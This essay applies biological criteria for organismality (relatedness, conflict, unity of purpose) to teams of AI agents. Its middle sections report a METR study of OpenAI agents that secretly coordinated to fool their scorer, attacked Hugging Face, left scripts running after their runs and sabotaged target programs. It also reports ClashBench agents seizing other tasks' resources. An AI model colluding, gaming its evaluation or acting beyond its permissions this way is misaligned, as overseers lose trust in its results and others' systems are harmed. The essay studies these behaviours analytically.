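Queller and Strassmann's own method supports a more functional reading. Their 2016 paper imagines "Theseus's fish", whose organs have all been replaced by animals of other species. The name comes from the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its parts are replaced one by one. One argument that it does is that it still works as a ship, and they think this has some force even if the new sail came from a tent. They treat whether the fish's parts cooperate without actual conflict as an empirical question, and don't rule the fish out based on where its parts came from. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* likewise praises their concept for being indifferent to how the parts inherit their traits. This is weaker support than it seems, because the parts that paper discusses, such as animals and their microbes,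 all inherit their traits somehow.

The philosopher Samir Okasha uses "unity of purpose" to mean that an organism's traits all work towards one overall goal. Gardner and Grafen similarly say that organisms look designed because all their adaptations appear to serve the same purpose, and West and colleagues describe a group that has become an organism as acting "with a single purpose". For living things the purpose is fitness, but unity of purpose requires only that the parts share a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* also separates evolutionary individuals, which reproduce and vary, from physiological individuals, which work as integrated wholes. A team of agents might be more like a physiological individual.

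Counting only parts that could act otherwise would answer the clock objection. Unity of purpose doesn't answer it, because a clock's wheels all serve one purpose too. A gearwheel has no other behaviour to choose, but a body cell can turn cancerous, a worker bee can lay eggs, and an AI agent with the right tools can delete a teammate's file, so low conflict among cells, bees or agents is informative. Queller and Strassmann's definition doesn't require that parts could act otherwise, but adding this condition would exclude clocks without excluding anything they classify as an organism.

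An experimenter can check whether an AI agent meets the condition by testing whether it has the means to obstruct other agents and whether it sometimes does so when its instructions or incentives change. The agents in ClashBench meet both requirements, because they took over other tasks' resources more often when they had permission to stop local processes. An agent that can only read files doesn't meet the first requirement with respect to those files, because it can't use them to obstruct the others.

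The history of animals weakens the objection about cheats. Bourke explains that complex multicellular life began when daughter cells stayed attached to the cell that produced them. The cells were genetically identical and too few for mutations to matter, so there was no potential conflict to overcome. If bodies could begin this way, a past temptation to cheat can't be a requirement for being an organism. Bourke adds, though, that earlier transitions had already dealt with conflicts among the genes inside each cell, and that as bodies grew larger, mutations that could cause cancer became a new threat. A group that starts without conflict must still withstand later temptations, and an experimenter can test whether a team would do so by giving its members something to gain from cheating.

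### Substitutes for inherited interests

Relatedness is useful to biologists because they can measure it without looking at the behaviour they want to explain. A good substitute for relatedness in AI agents should also be measurable independently of their behaviour, and it should stay fixed long enough to be useful for prediction.

An assigned task meets the first requirement because an observer can read it before the agent acts. But agents sometimes pursue other goals instead of that task or alongside it.

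Dispositions from training are closer to inherited traits. Training adjusts a model towards behaviour that earned high rewards, so the history of those rewards may explain a tendency to help or to compete. But the resulting tendency can differ from what was rewarded. Similarly, Gardner and Grafen argue that selection favours animals with more offspring of their own, but produces adaptations that serve inclusive fitness, which includes the offspring of relatives. Inferring an agent's interests from its behaviour also risks circular reasoning. If an observer assumes that an agent wants whatever it does, the observer cannot detect conflict when the agent holds back from something it would gain by doing. To avoid this, the observer has to measure a disposition in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another.

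Principals' interests are the only substitute on this list with clear stakes outside the computer. Getting an urgent appointment matters to a patient, whatever the agent prefers. This makes principals' interests the best standard for judging harm. They are less useful for predicting conflict between agents, because an agent may serve its principal badly. Agents with the same principal would also have no potential conflict by this standard, even if their instructions were incompatible.

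Selection among copies would provide something very close to biological fitness. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, later versions keep features of earlier ones, and companies adopt some more widely than others. An observer could then define an agent's interest as whatever leads people to make more copies of it. However, people usually choose a model, not one of the agents in a team. If 1,000 agents run on the same model, they gain or lose users together, so this kind of fitness can't reveal conflict among them. The features that spread may also have little to do with teamwork, since a customer might choose a model for its price.

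### Goals that agents get from each other

While working, agents can also take up goals that nobody assigned them. The most detailed evidence comes from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

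Each agent was supposed to work alone to break into its assigned program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and many began working together on ways to fool the software that would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

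These agents' assigned tasks were separate and gave them little reason to help or harm each other, yet some took serious risks for the group. Several tried to shut down their own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it, knowing that they would almost certainly fail their task if it didn't. Others left scripts to report on the scorer after their own run had ended, when the information could no longer help them. METR noticed no agents trying to free-ride by concentrating on their own tasks while urging others to do the research that everyone needed.

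Joining the attack may have been less selfless than it seems. METR used AI to label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most new agents did. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't check the labels in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
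| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The reasons at the top of the table would also have served an agent's own task. Several agents that sacrificed their runs believed they had already lost because they had seen the answer in a way they expected the scorer to punish, although it didn't actually check for this. One of them still had a very large budget left, and other agents had to persuade it to end its run. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had thought of leaving scripts behind, deleted its own shortly before finishing because it thought the risk to its task was greater than the benefit.

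Biologists use Hamilton's rule to explain altruism. It says that a gene for helping spreads if *rB* − *C* is greater than zero, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is how closely they are related. The agents' reasoning included a benefit (information that many others could use) and a cost (often small), but nothing like *r*, which is the reason a benefit to someone else counts. The agents' reason for counting benefits to others might have come from training, the messages or both. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

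*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) takes the incident as evidence that the internal dynamics of a collective can change its members' goals. It warns against romanticising the sacrifices as altruism, and notes that the reasons the agents wrote down may not be what caused their behaviour. Grinbaum's interpretation emphasises that agents started to treat the group's expectations as reasons to act. One agent that had promised to risk its run wrote that it "should obey collective", then tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

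Shared goals didn't prevent all friction. The agents invented signals for claiming a shared resource or vetoing a plan, but one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another found that someone had altered its work and suspected either recklessness or malice. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Most of these look like coordination failures, but the suspicion of malice resembles what happened among the three agents rewriting one program, and it could have turned an accident into a conflict.

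The agents' aims changed within days, which is the most important point for measurement. A worker bee's relatedness to her sisters stays the same whatever they do or tell her. A potential-conflict score calculated from these agents' assigned tasks would have been out of date soon after the first messages. An observer of a long-running collective therefore has to measure goals repeatedly, for example by occasionally giving agents choices in which their own task and the group's project require different actions.

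### Are copied weights like shared genes?

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Copies of a model have identical weights, so they can be compared to clones. Birch's essay, also called *The social organism*, quotes William Hamilton's prediction that clones should show the highest degree of mutual altruism and no competition except where it benefits them all. Real clones fall short of this because their cells mutate. In Tasmanian devils, some cancers even spread from one animal to another. Starting each generation from a single cell keeps such differences small, because the body begins nearly uniform again. Copied weights don't need this reset, because every copy of the file is identical.

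Copies of a model are more alike than the cells of any animal, but likeness alone does not make them cooperate better. Likeness matters among cells only because an egg cell passes on the genes it shares with a skin cell. By contrast, a model's weights don't spread when a copy finishes its task unless someone decides to run more copies. The copies' aims also depend heavily on their instructions, which is why copies of one model fought when given incompatible instructions.

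The OpenAI incident seems to point the other way. METR and Redwood estimated that 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal model, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. However, those agents were also taking the same test and facing the same scorer, so shared weights may have had little to do with their willingness to help. The shared weights may have made communication easier. Agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, and METR suggests they could do so because they ran on the same or similar models and were doing similar work. Mutual understanding helps a group coordinate, but it would also help rivals predict each other.

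An experimenter could separate the effects of shared weights from those of shared goals. Some agents could give up part of their own score to help a copy of themselves, and others could do the same for a different model, on the same terms and with the same instructions. If shared weights work like shared genes, agents should give up more for copies. The experimenter would also have to vary whether the agents know which model they are helping, since a worker bee that can't recognise her full sisters doesn't favour them. A clear preference for copies would show that the model is disposed to help them, but not that it gains anything by doing so.

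Twyman and Gardner's colony suggests a closer comparison, in which a running agent is like a sterile worker and the stored weights are like the queen, because new copies come only from the weights. If customers abandoned models whose copies wasted effort fighting each other, models whose copies settled disputes quickly would spread. The relevant colony would then be every running copy of the model, including copies that work for rival firms. That group is very different from the team whose cooperation an observer usually wants to measure.

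### Which criteria still apply

| Biological criterion | For AI agents | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| High cooperation | Transfers | Someone has to specify the result that counts |
| Stability across contexts | Transfers | The contexts should include some in which agents gain by obstructing each other |
| Low actual conflict | Needs revision | The agents must be able to obstruct each other, and their interests can't simply be inferred from the same behaviour |
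| Potential conflict | Needs revision | Incompatible tasks or stakes replace differences in inclusive fitness |
| Unity of purpose | Needs revision | The observer has to say whose purpose it is |
| Mutual dependence | Needs revision | Agents need each other to finish the job, not to reproduce |
| Having evolved to cooperate | Lapses | Training can provide a history, but not one of inherited interests |
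| Relatedness | Lapses | Identical weights don't create a common interest |
| No selection within the group | Lapses | It applies again if someone copies agents selectively |

The criterion of mutual dependence changes a lot when it is revised for AI agents. West and colleagues require that the parts of a new organism can reproduce only as members of the whole. Whether agents meet the revised criterion depends on the task. The pairs in CooperBench didn't depend on each other, because a single agent could build both features and usually did better. The agents in He and colleagues' DocSweep test did, because none could read all the documents in full. The same agents could therefore be mutually dependent on one task and not on the next, whereas a heart cell always needs the rest of the body.

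Losing relatedness is more serious, because nothing replaces it for predicting how the parts would behave without restraint. With AI agents, an observer has to remove the restraint and see what they do, then repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the other agents change.
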